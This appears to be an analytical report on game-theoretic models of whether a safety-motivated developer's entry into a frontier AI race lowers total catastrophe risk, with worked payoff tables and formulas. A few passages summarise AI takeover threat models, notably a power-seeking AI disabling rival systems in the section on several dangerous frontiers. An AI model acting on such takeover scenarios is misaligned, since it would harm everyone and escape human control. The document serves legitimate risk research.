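# Game-theoretic models of safety-motivated entry into frontier AI races

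## The question and the parts of a race model

A small group of companies competes to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Founders of several of these companies think the technology could cause a global catastrophe, but they argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be a developer that takes the danger seriously. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check that reasoning. Since at least 2013, researchers have used it to build race models of AI development, which are simplified contests where developers compete to finish a powerful technology first and can gain ground by cutting back on safety.

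### The justification as a claim

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI and that, if so, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit. Altman did not say in it what was wrong with Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to evidence the court received before the trial, the two men agreed that year to build AI more responsibly and safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook, an agreement that led to OpenAI.

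Anthropic, a later entrant, makes the same argument in general terms. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the intended character of the company's Claude models, calls Anthropic's position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stated the comparison most exactly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we ...".

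The justification for a careful developer entering the race is that its entry lowers total risk, meaning the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, whichever developer causes it. Let R(in) be total risk with the careful developer in the race and R(out) be total risk without it. The justification holds if R(in) is smaller than R(out) and fails otherwise. It may fail even if the careful developer's own system is very safe, because its presence can make the other developers hurry. Amodei grants part of this, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better practice with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

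Even if someone will build AI anyway, another developer joining the race can change when it is built and how much safety work goes into it. No one can look up the size of this effect, because history shows at most one of the two outcomes, with that developer or without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A race model is one way to supply the missing argument, because its author must state what the rivals would have done if the developer had stayed out.

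Developers also disagree about how their entry is meant to help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) groups Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who each justify acceleration by a belief that they are better at safety than their rivals. Amodei rejects this description. He says his "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices where job candidates and customers can see them, so that rivals copy them to compete. He does not mean rushing to finish safe AI before others finish unsafe AI. The two accounts need different models, but the same test applies to both.

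### Players, choices and payoffs

The players in a race model may be companies or countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states, one ahead in the technology and one behind.

Each player chooses between speed and safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team has some capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 that chooses safety 0.2 and scores 0.4, and the weaker team's AI has an 80%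 chance of causing a disaster.

Other modellers treat the choice as one of timing. In Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, firms' models improve with development time, but the advantage of being first tempts firms to release early. In Tan's model, the probability that the system is safe after research time τ is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which safety research succeeds. Each further year of research adds less to this probability. If λ is 0.5 per year, the system is safe with probability 39% after one year, 63% after two and 86% after four.

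Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a handicap that a team accepts, while Tan treats it as knowledge that accumulates until someone deploys. In Tan's model, anything that ends the race sooner therefore reduces safety, even if the same developer wins.

Only the winner gets the prize, but a catastrophe harms everyone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, likewise assume that a disaster affects all states, whichever state deployed the technology. In a third possible outcome, a rival wins and its system works. Armstrong and colleagues use enmity, written *e*, to measure how bad this is for a team. A team gets 1 if it succeeds itself, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

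In a small example that combines these parts, two developers, A and B, can each go slow or fast. A slow winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast winner has a 30% chance. If both choose the same speed, each is equally likely to win. Otherwise, the fast one wins. Each developer values its own safe win at 100 points, its rival's safe win at 20 (an enmity of 0.8), and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are illustrative.

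| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A 54, B 54; total risk 10% | A 14, B 70; total risk 30% |
| **A goes fast** | A 70, B 14; total risk 30% | A 42, B 42; total risk 30% |

The points are averages over the possible outcomes. When both developers go slow, the winner's system works nine times in ten. If it works, each developer is equally likely to be the winner (100 points) or the loser (20 points), for an average of 60, so each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 points.

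A's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what B does. If B goes slow, A gets 70 by going fast and 54 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 42 by going fast and 14 by going slow. Going fast is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 42 each, although they would each get 54 if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a matrix of this kind as the view of those who advocate racing, then disputes that view. It also warns against reading anything into such numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify a dominant strategy, but comparing R(in) with R(out) requires actual probabilities.

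The cell where both go fast is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Developers need not work it out in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could get there in small steps. One team would trim its safety a little, the others would respond, and the trimming would continue until no team gained from a further cut. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Of the cells in the table where both developers make the same choice, this one has the lowest combined score, and its total risk is three times that of mutual restraint.

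### Five ways to be careful

In the broadest sense, a careful developer accepts less catastrophic risk than its rivals for a given gain. This definition leaves the reason open, and modellers put the difference in different parts of the model. The table can show how much this choice matters if only A is made careful and B stays the same. In the original numbers, A gains 16 points by going fast when B is slow (70 rather than 54) and 28 points when B is fast (42 rather than 14).

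Lower enmity means that A minds less if B wins safely. If A's enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, B's safe victory is worth 80 points to A. A then prefers to go slow if B goes slow, by 81 points to 70, but still prefers to go fast if B goes fast, by 63 to 56.

Founders who worry about safety do not always have this trait. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). The email, which Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, said that they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create one. Someone who fears a rival's dictatorship fears the rival's success, even if the rival's AI has no technical flaws. In a race model, this fear is high enmity with a public-spirited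 motive, and it pushes towards speed.

A developer may instead assign a larger loss to catastrophe. Suppose A scores a catastrophe at −100 and keeps its other scores the same. If B is slow, A now prefers to go slow, which scores 44 points against 40 for going fast. If B is fast, A still prefers to go fast by 28 points, because a fast developer wins whether A goes slow or fast, so both of A's scores drop by the same 30 points.

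A higher estimate of the danger can also produce this behaviour. If A believes that a fast winner causes catastrophe 60% of the time, going fast against a slow B is worth only 40 points to it, so it goes slow, which is worth 54. But A's belief does not change the actual danger, so anyone calculating total risk has to use the true probability. Since A and B disagree about that probability, at least one of them must be wrong. Better evidence could bring their estimates closer, but it could not resolve a difference in what they care about.

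Worry about AI in general slows A down in some cells of the table, but A speeds up if it is worried about B's AI in particular. Tan models a developer that thinks it is more likely than its rival to build safely. If A believes this, and puts the risk from its own fast system at 30% and from B's at 60%, its gain from going fast against a fast B rises from 28 points to 31.

Better safety technique lowers the risk without changing A's preferences. Suppose A knows how to halve the risk at either speed, to 5% when slow and 15% when fast. If both developers go fast, total risk drops from 30% to 22.5%, the average of A's 15% and B's 30%. But A also has more reason to go fast, because doing so now adds less risk. Its gain from going fast against a slow B rises from 16 points to 28.5, so we shouldn't expect a developer with better safety technique to go slow.

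The last possibility is a self-imposed limit on speed, which removes A's fast option whatever A prefers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a similar limit, called pacing, which holds the growth of capabilities to a rate at which risk prevention can keep up. In the table, if the limit binds only A, B goes fast and wins, and total risk is 30%, the same as if A had raced. This assumes that the faster developer always wins and that B ignores A's example, and relaxing either assumption may change the result. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, with government support. Such a limit would bind all the developers it covers at once, so it belongs in a different model from unilateral restraint.

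Real companies claim several of these traits at once. Amodei says Anthropic develops strong technical methods (technique) and builds at "the pace needed to get it right" (a speed limit). In the table, these two traits change A's behaviour in opposite directions, so the statement that "a careful developer lowers the risk" is ambiguous until its author says which kind of carefulness they mean.

### Three comparisons

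The other source of confusion is the baseline. Take the A that has better technique, and ask whether its presence lowers total risk.

Total risk is lower with A in the race than with a careless developer in its place. Two developers with B's technique would both go fast, creating a total risk of 30%. If A replaces one of them, the total risk is 22.5%.

Comparing A's entry with no entry can give the opposite result. If B were the only developer, it would have nobody to beat. Going slow would be worth 90 points to it and going fast 70, so it would go slow, and total risk would be 10%. If A enters, going fast becomes the best choice for both developers, and total risk rises to 22.5%. A is the same in both calculations, and the result differs only because its entry is compared with a different alternative.

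Much of the argument over safety-motivated entry arises because people switch between these baselines. Anthropic's phrase about ceding ground to less careful developers presupposes a fixed number of places at the frontier, one of which a careless company would take if a careful one did not. That may sometimes be right, for instance if the same investors and engineers would otherwise have gone to another laboratory. If the newcomer instead adds one more competitor, it is wrong to compare it with a careless company in the same place. Musk's account of 2015 does not fit the assumption of fixed places well. He testified, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, which sounds much like B without a competitor. The testimony does not settle whether Google would have used such a lead to go slowly.

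Whether A should later leave the race is a separate question from whether it should enter, because by then its entry has had its effects. Suppose A has been racing for some years. If B would slow down once A left, total risk would fall back to 10%, and A should leave. But B may now have investors to satisfy, or other rivals that A's success drew in. If B keeps going fast regardless, A's departure raises total risk from 22.5% to 30%. In that case A should not have entered but should now stay, so a good case for staying is not evidence that A was right to enter.

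Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition for leaving depends only on the technology, but the effect of leaving on total risk also depends on the rivals. If B would relax once A left, A's leaving lowers total risk even when safe AI is possible.

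## How entry changes who wins and how fast the race ends

The two-developer table allowed only one slow speed and one fast speed, so it could not show how much sooner a race ends when another developer joins. One response to the fear of a ruinous machine, described in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), is to build other machines that take control of the world "even earlier without destroying it". This plan puts a safer developer in front, but it also ends the race earlier, leaving safety researchers less time.

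The model below separates the effect of entry on who wins from its effect on how fast the race ends. It is an unpublished illustration made for this report, and its numbers are not estimates of real risk.

### A race with finishing rates

Each developer *i* has a finishing rate v_i. At a rate of 0.10 a year, a developer that has not yet finished has roughly a 10% chance of finishing in the coming year, however long it has already worked. This assumption keeps the algebra short, but it is a simplification, because real projects get closer to their goal over time. Economists have studied similar races, mostly for patents, for decades. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, start their account of that work with a 1979 model by Loury. They point out that research in the older models creates no shared danger, so a model of an AI race has to add one.

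Here the first developer to finish wins, and the race stops. Developer *i* has a risk coefficient a_i, the probability that its system would cause a catastrophe if the developer won on the first day. Safety research continues during the race, and after T years it has multiplied this probability by e^(−σT), whoever wins, where σ is the rate of safety progress. If σ is 0.10 a year, each year of research removes a little under a tenth of the remaining risk. Tan's formula has the same form, with a coefficient of 1.

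Write v for the sum of all the finishing rates. The probability that nobody has finished by time T is e^(−vT), so the race lasts 1/v years on average. Whenever it ends, developer *i* is the winner with probability v_i/v, and the winner's average coefficient is therefore (sum of v_i a_i)/v. The average of e^(−σT) over all finishing times, each weighted by its probability density v e^(−vT), is v/(v + σ). Since the winner's identity does not depend on when the race ends, the two averages multiply:

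total risk = [(sum of v_i a_i) / v] × [v / (v + σ)] = (sum of v_i a_i) / (v + σ)

The first bracket depends on who is likely to win. The second is the speed factor, the average share of the original danger that remains when somebody finishes. It is close to 1 if the race runs much faster than safety research and close to 0 if the race runs much slower.

### The entry condition

Suppose the incumbents have a combined rate of 0.20 a year and a coefficient of 0.60, and σ is 0.10. The race then lasts five years on average, the speed factor is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds, and total risk is 0.60 × 2/3, or 40%.

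A careful developer now enters with a rate of 0.10 and a coefficient of 0.30, which is half the coefficient of its rivals. For the moment the rivals do not react, although real ones might speed up or slow down. The average race shortens to three years and four months, and total risk falls to (0.12 + 0.03)/0.40, or 37.5%.

This very careful entrant reduces total risk by only 2.5 percentage points. The winner's average coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.50, which would have cut total risk by 6.7 points at the old speed (the winner-identity effect). But the speed factor rises from 0.67 to 0.75, which adds back 4.2 points (the aggregate-speed effect). The table holds the incumbents fixed and varies only the entrant's coefficient.

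| Entrant's coefficient | Winner's average coefficient | Winner-identity effect (points) | Aggregate-speed effect (points) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 0.60 | – | – | 40.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | −6.7 | +4.2 | 37.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | −4.4 | +4.4 | 40.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | −2.2 | +4.7 | 42.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +5.0 | 45.0% |

The size of each effect depends on which change is made first. For the entrant at 0.30, changing the speed first gives effects of +5.0 and −7.5 points, but the total is a fall of 2.5 points in either order.

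An entrant at 0.50 is more careful than its rivals and still makes things worse. The break-even coefficient is 0.40, the same number as the total risk before entry, and this is no coincidence. Call that earlier risk R, and give the entrant a rate v_e and a coefficient a_e. By the formula, the incumbents' sum of v_i a_i equals R(v + σ). Total risk after entry is therefore

[R(v + σ) + v_e a_e] / (v + σ + v_e)

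and subtracting R leaves a change of

v_e (a_e − R) / (v + σ + v_e).

The rate and the denominator are both positive, so entry lowers total risk only if the entrant's coefficient, a_e, is smaller than the present total risk, R. Being below the rivals' coefficient is not enough, because R is that coefficient multiplied by a speed factor that is less than 1 whenever safety research makes progress.

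When the entrant wins, it ends a race that would otherwise have continued, with more safety research along the way. The rivals' eventual system would therefore have been safer than anything they could have finished at that moment. The entrant's system has to be safer than that later system, and R measures how dangerous the later system would be.

Fixed finishing dates give the same kind of condition. Suppose an incumbent with a coefficient of 0.60 will finish in year ten. An entrant that finishes in year five removes five years of research. With σ at 0.10, it lowers total risk only if its coefficient is below 0.60 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.36. An entrant that finishes one month before the incumbent lowers total risk if its coefficient is below about 0.595. An entrant that would finish after year ten does not affect total risk.

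The condition is stricter when the field is moving slowly. With incumbents at 0.60 and a combined rate of 0.05 a year (an average wait of 20 years), the break-even coefficient is 0.20. At a combined rate of 1 a year, it is about 0.55. Founders who join a slow field with few serious competitors therefore need to be much safer than the incumbents, while a late entrant to a fast race needs only a modest safety advantage. An argument for entering in 2026 may not justify entering in 2015, when the end of the race looked further away.

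The entrant's own speed does not appear in the condition and affects only the size of the change in risk. At a coefficient of 0.30 and a rate of 0.30 instead of 0.10, the entrant would bring total risk down to 35%, so a developer that meets the condition reduces risk more the faster it goes. This result suits a company that wants to race, but it depends on the coefficient staying the same at the higher speed. If the entrant tripled its rate by taking fewer precautions and its coefficient rose to 0.45, total risk would be 42.5%. At the original rate of 0.10, a developer that believes its coefficient is 0.30 when it is really 0.50 raises total risk by 2.5 points while expecting to lower it by the same amount.

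### Whose chances the entrant takes

With constant finishing rates, an entrant reduces every incumbent's chance of winning by the same proportion. If one incumbent was twice as likely to win as another, it still is afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a different contest with the same property. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is its arrival date and κ measures how much an early arrival counts. For a given κ, the ratio of two labs' chances depends only on the gap between their arrival dates, so a third lab cannot change the odds between them. Both models therefore assume proportional displacement and provide no evidence for it.

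Suppose two equally fast incumbents carry risks of 20% and 40%, so total risk is 30%. An entrant with a risk of 15% takes 25 percentage points of winning probability. If the speed of the race stays fixed, the change in total risk depends only on how many of those points each incumbent loses.

| Source of the 25 points | Entrant's risk 15% | Entrant's risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All from the safer incumbent | 28.75% | 31.25% |
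| In proportion | 26.25% | 28.75% |
| All from the riskier incumbent | 23.75% | 26.25% |

An entrant with a 15% risk lowers total risk in every row, but by 6.25 points if it takes all its chances from the riskier incumbent and by only 1.25 if it takes them from the safer one. An entrant with a 25% risk is still safer than the average incumbent, but it raises total risk if all its chances come from the safer one. With speed fixed, each point of winning probability that the entrant takes from a developer changes total risk in proportion to the entrant's risk minus that developer's. Entry therefore lowers total risk only if the entrant is safer than the developers it displaces, on average, weighting each by the winning probability it loses.

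The top row is a concern because Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on job candidates and customers who notice good safety practices. Without the new company, these people might well have chosen the most careful of the old ones, so a newcomer that attracts them could weaken its nearest ally. But investors who only want exposure to the fastest-growing company may have been about to fund the least careful one, and their money would push the result towards the bottom row.

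A common argument against pausing also involves a claim about displacement. In an essay for Time, Grace reports the worry that if one responsible developer paused, a less responsible one would decide what happens to everybody. That may be true, but the safer lab's chance of winning could also pass to another fairly careful lab. Under proportional displacement, the remaining labs divide that chance according to their existing strength, so the worry is well founded only if the strong labs are reckless.

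An entrant that takes staff, computers or money from an incumbent may also slow that incumbent down, which changes both effects. If the incumbents in the first example are two developers with rates of 0.10 each and coefficients of 0.40 and 0.80, total risk is still 40%. The entrant, with a coefficient of 0.50 and a rate of 0.10, raises total risk to 42.5% if the incumbents keep their resources. If it instead takes over all the resources of one incumbent, the race runs no faster than before entry. Total risk then falls to 30% if that incumbent is the developer with the 0.80 coefficient, and rises to 43.3% if it is the one with the 0.40 coefficient.

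More generally, slowing a rival helps only if its coefficient is above the current total risk R. If its coefficient is below R, slowing it does harm, for the same reason that adding such a rival would help.

A new company usually brings some extra resources and diverts some existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model the two cases separately in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, extra resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also raises total speed, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. So even an entrant that brings no new resources to the industry can speed up the race.

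### One dangerous winner or several dangerous frontiers

The analysis so far has assumed that only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption, as does Currie (2026) in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student's draft that builds on their model. Once the winner's level of AI use is given, the loser's choice does not affect anyone's payoff. In such a model, a developer that loses the race does no direct damage by taking part.

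This requires the first system to prevent all the others from doing harm. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explicitly assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from being created. If the first is aligned, meaning that its goals fit what people want, all later ones will be too. If it is misaligned, no later system can repair the damage.

Whether a first system could do this depends partly on timing. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an AI that seeks power and tries to disable its competitors before they can protect themselves. It succeeds if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag behind it plus the time the second system needs to build a defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3. If the second system is 60 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 63, so the first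 system wins. If it is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18, and both survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that the lag behind the leader shrinks as more projects compete. An entrant can therefore change which kind of model applies. Even if it never comes first, it may narrow the lag enough that several powerful systems coexist instead of one project winning decisively.

In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab has its own frontier (the most capable system it has built), and a catastrophe at any of these frontiers ruins everybody. Building the most capable system therefore does not protect a lab from the danger that system poses. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares this to several cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first.

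Gan adds up danger from several sources using cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe summed over time. If the labs' cumulative hazards are H_1, H_2 and so on, total risk is 1 − e^(−(H_1 + H_2 + …)). Because the hazards are summed rather than averaged, even a careful lab adds a positive amount to the sum.

Suppose two incumbents would each cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, and an entrant would do so with probability 5%. Suppose also that entry doesn't change the speed of the race and that every developer is equally likely to win. If only the winner's system is dangerous, entry lowers total risk from 20% to 15%. If every developer's frontier system is dangerous and the accidents are independent, entry lowers the probability of no catastrophe from 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.608, so total risk rises from 36% to 39.2%.

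The entrant is four times as safe as its rivals in both calculations. In the second, even an entrant with a 1% risk would raise total risk unless it slowed its rivals, made their systems safer or took their place. The entrant with a 5% risk adds 0.051 to its rivals' combined cumulative hazard of 0.446, so their hazard has to fall by more than 11.5% for entry to reduce total risk. If the entrant drives one rival out of the race, total risk drops to 24%.

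Modellers can unintentionally hide this extra danger. Gan's main version divides a fixed industry hazard equally among the labs, so at a given speed three labs are exactly as dangerous as two. He does this to isolate how the number of labs affects their incentives, and he says it does not estimate the physical risk of adding a real frontier. In an alternative version, he fixes the hazard per frontier, so a fourth lab working like the other three raises the total by a third. The equal danger in the main version is a simplifying assumption, so it is not evidence that an extra lab is harmless.

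In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an intermediate case, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research and institutions improve. Two firms at the same level of capability are no more dangerous than one, so a careful entrant that stays behind the leader would not directly change the danger. If it overtakes the leader, it pushes the frontier further ahead of the threshold, and its good intentions do not reduce the danger. It could reduce the danger only by changing how fast the leader advances or by raising the threshold.

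Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single dominant system would therefore probably be misaligned, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as partners in a coalition. An additional developer would then have some value even if it did not win. But the argument depends on the aligned minority being strong enough to matter, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict between the systems could kill people as bystanders.

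The outlook is worse if any one misaligned system can destroy everyone, even a system built by a loser of the race. In that case, according to an author's comment under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, mutual pausing can be the only equilibrium at high levels of danger. Building a second system no longer protects anybody from the first, so the main reason for safety-motivated entry disappears.

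### Does a slower race mean a safer one?

The aggregate-speed effect depends on σ, the rate at which waiting makes AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual argument for a positive σ, which is that a race leaves the world less time to work on alignment, takes resources away from safety research and makes it harder for the competing countries to cooperate on that research.

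Whether entry helps can depend on the value of σ. Gan uses 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year, which is about ten times the value in the examples above. At that rate, a year of safety research cuts later danger by almost two thirds. Total risk would be only 9.7% with the original incumbents, and the careful entrant at 0.30 would raise it to about 11%, whereas the same entrant lowered the risk at σ = 0.10. The result reverses because entry leaves less time for safety research, and that lost time matters more when the research is more effective.

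Gan chose his figure so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 40% was originally for government limits on each company's risk, not a pause. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes applying it to a pause as a modelling assumption. A developer that claims its entry lowers total risk therefore relies on a value of σ that these papers assume rather than estimate.

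The simple model also assumes that safety knowledge grows over time regardless of progress at the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* presents a counterargument from supporters of racing. Researchers may need the most capable systems to study how such systems fail, since results from weaker ones often do not carry over. Capable systems may also do part of the alignment research themselves. If so, slowing capabilities would slow safety work too.

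An entrant could then raise σ by bringing better systems forward. It could also raise σ by sharing safety methods that its rivals adopt. Suppose its arrival increases σ by Δσ for either reason. Repeating the earlier algebra with the new σ changes the entry condition to

a_e < R × (1 + Δσ / v_e).

In the worked example, with R at 40% and an entrant rate of 0.10, the break-even coefficient is 0.40 if σ stays at 0.10, 0.50 if entry raises σ to 0.125, and 0.60 if entry raises it to 0.15. In the last case, safety research speeds up by half, as much as the race does, so the aggregate-speed effect vanishes and being safer than the incumbents is enough.

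This is probably the best way for a moderately careful developer to pass the test, but the research has to reach whoever wins. A developer that keeps its methods to itself lowers its own coefficient, which the formula already counts, and leaves σ unchanged. *Against racing to AGI* disagrees with the supporters of racing it describes and argues that a race would make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

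Waiting may itself be dangerous. Gan separates two sources of hazard. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it builds up with each gain in capability. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up over time. Slowing down lets people reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the state hazard at that level for longer.

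If state hazard is the only danger and it does not grow with capability, delay is harmful even though safety research makes progress. For example, if the hazard starts at 5% a year and declines at σ = 0.10 as researchers learn, the probability of catastrophe is 18% over a five-year race and 27% over a ten-year race. A longer race adds years that are safer than the early ones but still carry some risk, and it does not make the early years any safer.

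Slowing a race gives labs more time to learn about safety but also prolongs exposure to danger, and in Gan's figures the two effects can be close in size. He studies the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every domain. If racing labs would cross it in 18 months, lengthening it by one month removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through extra exposure. If they would cross it in nine months, the extra knowledge removes about the same amount, 0.110, but the extra exposure adds 0.064, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. Without safety learning, only the exposure effect remains, so slowing down never reduces risk.

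The timing of a delay also matters. At the start of the takeoff period, state hazard in Gan's calibration works out to about 0.2% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that a month at the hazard rate reached by the end of a full-speed run would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. Half of that hazard is step hazard, which a pause would stop, but the other half would still carry a risk of more than 40% in the first month of the pause. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and pausing at the most dangerous moment would be an example.

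Exposure can be added to the small model as well. Let systems already in use cause a catastrophe at a constant rate μ a year until somebody finishes, and suppose that safety research does not reduce this particular danger. The race then ends in one of two ways, a catastrophe along the way or a finish, and total risk becomes

μ / (v + μ) + (sum of v_i a_i) / (v + μ + σ).

With the original incumbents and μ at 0.05, the probability of a catastrophe before anyone finishes is 20% and the probability that the winner causes one is 34.3%, for a total risk of 54.3%. Adding an entrant with a rate of 0.10 and the same danger as the incumbents, 0.60, lowers the first probability to 14.3% and raises the second to 40%, so total risk stays at 54.3%. At this value of μ, the harm from a faster race and the benefit of a shorter wait cancel out, so any entrant below 0.60 reduces total risk.

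If safety research made no progress (σ = 0) and the exposure remained, total risk would be 68% before entry, and an entrant at 0.65 would lower it slightly, to 67.1%. Even a developer more reckless than every incumbent could then defend its entry on the grounds that it lowers total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

That defence assumes that the danger ends when somebody finishes the race. Gan assumes this too, and suggests as one reason that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the main risks could arise long after the first AGI exists. It lists takeover by misaligned systems, deliberate misuse by whoever controls AI and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If so, a faster race only moves people sooner from the risks of today's systems to those of stronger ones, which does not make them safer.

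## More developers, total speed and corner-cutting

In the calculations above, the incumbents kept the same speed and precautions when a newcomer arrived, but real developers can change both. A modeller can isolate the effect of the number of developers by making them all identical, so that any change in total risk comes from that number alone. Having more developers may make each one cut more corners, and it may also end the race sooner.

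### Why a crowd cuts corners

Armstrong and colleagues' model isolates corner-cutting because it doesn't include how long the race takes. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Safety ranges only from 0 to 1, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to safety. If μ is 10, a team that goes from full safety to none gains 1 point, while capabilities can differ by up to 10. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team beats the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

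In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues consider this close to reality, since developers know their staff and budgets but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and then one team lowers its own by a small amount, ε. This changes who wins only if that team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. If capabilities are uniformly distributed over a range of length μ, the probability of this is ε/μ, regardless of the number of teams.

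On average, a win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Turning a loss into a win therefore gains *es*, and the expected benefit of the trim is ε*es*/μ. The cost is that the team's own system becomes more dangerous by ε. That matters only if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

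s = μ / (ne), or s = 1 if this number is larger than 1.

Total risk is 1 − *s*. When μ and *e* both equal 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

In this derivation, adding a team makes each team less likely to be the one whose system gets built, so each has less to lose from building a dangerous system. This is the only effect of the number of teams. An extra team does not make cutting safety any more effective at winning.

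In some races an extra team does not change the risk. If μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives 4/*n*, so up to four teams all choose total safety, and a fifth raises total risk from zero to 20%. The number of teams and their enmity affect risk only through their product, so halving enmity allows twice as many teams at the same risk.

One way to lower enmity is a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model. By the paper's formula, if every firm pledged half its prize to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would in effect halve, and four firms would be as safe as two without the pledge.

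Adding teams always increases the danger if every team knows the others' capabilities, but can reduce it if each team knows only its own. In the second case, strong teams can be careful and only weak ones gamble. A larger field is less likely to have a weak winner, which can outweigh the extra pressure on each team. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises total risk from 19% to 44%. At μ = 6, it lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. The effect reverses near μ = 3.8, where total risk has already fallen to about 5%, so at this enmity adding teams lowers risk only in races that are already fairly safe.

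### Does each developer work harder?

Armstrong and colleagues leave out time, which is the main concern of economists who study patent races. Those economists have not settled whether a firm tries harder when it has more rivals.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has *n* identical firms compete for a single prize. A firm that spends *x* obtains a finishing rate *h*, as in the race with finishing rates above, and further spending eventually buys less extra speed. If *V* is the value of the prize, *a* the combined rate of the rivals and *r* the discount rate, the firm's expected profit is

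V h / (a + h + r) − x.

The firm pays *x* at the start, whatever happens afterwards. Each additional rival makes this money more likely to be wasted, so once there are two firms, each spends less as more enter.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, change the timing of the costs. Their firms pay *x* per year until somebody wins, plus a fixed fee at the start. Leaving out the fee, expected profit becomes

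(V h − x) / (a + h + r).

An extra rival still reduces each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the race, so firms pay for less time. A high rate of spending therefore costs less in total, and each firm now spends more as the number of firms grows.

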